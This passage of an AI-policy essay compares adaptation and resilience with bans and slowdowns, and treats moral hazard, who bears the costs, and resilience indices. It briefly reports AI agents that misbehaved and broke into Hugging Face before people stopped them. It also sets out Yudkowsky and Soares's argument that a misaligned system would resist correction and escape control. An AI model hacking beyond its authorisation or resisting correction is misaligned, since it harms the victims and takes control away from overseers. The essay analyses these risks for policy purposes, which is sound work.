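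The events of 2026 give mixed support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misalignment. They argue that a misbehaving AI system will fail in minor tasks first, and that people will shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. OpenAI's agents did misbehave weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, which gave the kind of warning Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the redesign came only after the attack. People did stop the agents, however, and the damage was limited.

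Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures they favour, including open releases and competition between regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance if AI begins to improve itself. A government that waits for clear evidence of a break may have little time left to act.

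### The case for not building what nobody can control

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

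1. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, and can't reliably choose or check what a system will aim for.
2. A system with the wrong aims would have a reason to prevent people from correcting it.
3. If it were much more capable than people, it would probably succeed.
4. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would get a second attempt after this one.

If all four steps are right, adaptation can't help, because all four conditions for its failure hold. The argument doesn't depend on a precise probability. If the harm is permanent and affects everyone, it seems fair to ask the developer for evidence of safety rather than the public for evidence of danger. Regulators already do this for medicines and nuclear reactors.

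The third step is the least certain. Gruetzemacher's physical safeguards are meant to make it false, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view behind it because they expect people to keep control of important decisions. A ban would also need a test of whether developers can control a system, and scientists have not agreed on one. The ban would have to bind every country able to build such a system, and whoever enforced it would gain a great deal of power.

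A slowdown is less restrictive than a ban. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) summarises the case made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He wants to slow progress enough for safety research and independent testing to catch up. The column adds that most businesses would lose little. In a survey, 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, but the share using agents was below 10% in almost every business function. This is a fair point about office productivity, but it leaves out what medicine or cyber defence might lose from slower progress.

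People can also agree about the danger and still disagree about restrictions. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but argues that their policies may be right, because slowing down would hold back defenders while adversaries continued. The disagreement then depends on whether rivals would slow down too, which is more a question about treaties and inspections than about AI.

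The objections to nonproliferation are strongest for capabilities that many people already have, and weaker for a system that nobody has built. An unbuilt system has no copies to leak or recall, and only a few companies and states could afford to build the first one. A government could therefore leave fraud and most cyberattacks to adaptation and still require evidence of control before anyone trains a system that might permanently escape it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, themselves favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", although they want resilience at its centre and consider resilience the most neglected part.

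### Does preparing for harm excuse causing it?

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the consequences. With AI, the worry is that developers will release dangerous models more readily if everyone else has prepared for them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related objection, that talk of resilience makes AI seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people who have to live with it.

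The same dispute arose over climate change. In 1992 Al Gore called adapting to it a kind of laziness, though he later said he had been wrong not to support adaptation alongside cutting emissions. On road safety, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with safer cars drove less carefully, and that this cancelled out the benefit. But in 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that US seat-belt laws reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign of more careless driving.

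Seat belts are only a partial analogy, because a careless driver may be hurt in the crash, whereas an AI developer can leave most of the damage to others. Suppose a company would gain £5 million by releasing a model early, the release would do £100 million of damage, and the company would have to pay for 10% of it. The company would owe £10 million in compensation, so it waits. If hospitals and banks prepare so well that the damage falls to £40 million, the company would owe only £4 million, so it releases the model, and society suffers £40 million of damage that it would have avoided without the preparation.

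Stopping the preparations would be a poor solution, since attackers and less careful developers would remain. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would owe £40 million and would still wait. Resilience and liability therefore work better together. The moral hazard arises because resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", which Kapoor and Narayanan present as an advantage.

So far there is little evidence that preparation has made AI companies more reckless. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it blamed competition rather than better defences elsewhere. Its Glasswing programme combined preparation with restraint by withholding a model while partners fixed flaws. Preparation can also make restrictions easier to impose, since a minister is more willing to order a shutdown if hospitals can keep running through it.

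### Who pays, and who is left exposed?

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to be normal. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems. Jackson concludes that a country that handles accidents well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first, because what matters is the benefit minus the damage. But he deliberately leaves out how benefits and damage are divided within a country, so a country could win by his measure even if the damage fell on people who gained nothing.

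Small organisations are at a disadvantage because many security costs don't shrink with size. A specialist who costs £80,000 a year takes 0.008% of a hospital group's £1 billion budget but 8% of a clinic's £1 million budget. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems with weak defences. They want public money for AI-assisted security testing of these systems, and rewards for people who report flaws in them.

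Governments tend not to provide resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies and let them bear the cost. A levy on developers could pay for some of the defences. It would also reduce the moral hazard a little, but only if a company's contribution rose with the danger of its models.

Poorer countries have less money to defend themselves, and most can't order a leading AI developer to change or withdraw a model because no such company is based there. In April 2022 a criminal gang hacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, which lost its digital tax and customs systems for weeks. The new president declared a national emergency, and the US later gave $25 million to strengthen the country's defences. A smaller country, or one less friendly with the US, might have had to manage without outside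 help.

Poorer countries' low use of AI gives them some protection against outages, but none against a pandemic that starts elsewhere. At the end of 2021, a year after COVID-19 vaccinations began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Fixes for widely used free software are easier to share than vaccines because anyone can install them, although they may not work on old devices. Paying for these fixes may be one of the cheapest ways for rich countries to protect poorer ones.

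### Can anyone measure a society's resilience?

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare how well countries could withstand AI-enabled cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, using measurable indicators grouped under three headings.

| Heading | What it covers | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Extreme poverty, tax revenue as a share of GDP, reliance on digital services |
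| Coping capacity | Ability to respond and recover straight away | Number of security professionals, speed of installing fixes, medical stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce risk | Training programmes, security standards, screening of DNA orders |

The team tried the framework on Australia with public data but did not give the country a score. Some of the data were out of date, and the team had no ideal level or results from other countries to judge Australia's figures against. They still identified possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and better security in government. They left out loss of control because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it.

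Nobody has checked whether countries that do well on the indicators suffer less harm. In 2019 a similar measure, the Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues used for Australia, ranked the US and the UK as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both then had high death tolls from COVID-19. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, though the US did much worse than its score suggested. An index may therefore be useful for finding general weaknesses but still be badly wrong about a particular country.

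Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could set safeguards according to each country's resilience. This would work poorly against attackers, who can use a less restricted model in a well-defended country to attack a badly defended one. It could also leave students in poorer countries with more restricted models.

Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They chose 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt an agent quickly, reports incidents publicly and compensates people for errors. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

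Microsoft's documents covered the indicators best where safety also helps sell products, such as checking agents' identities and providing security tools. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as fixed red lines, emergency shutdowns and help for people harmed by an agent. Some guidance left customers responsible for using agents safely. Counting mentions would have been misleading, because risk thresholds had more matching passages than any other indicator, yet fixed red lines were among the gaps.

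The study covers only Microsoft, and it measures what the company publishes rather than what it does. Nobody has yet checked whether independent readers would classify the passages in the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. Until somebody does, a regulator could use the indicators as a list of questions to ask a company, but it shouldn't treat a good result as evidence that the company's agents are safe.
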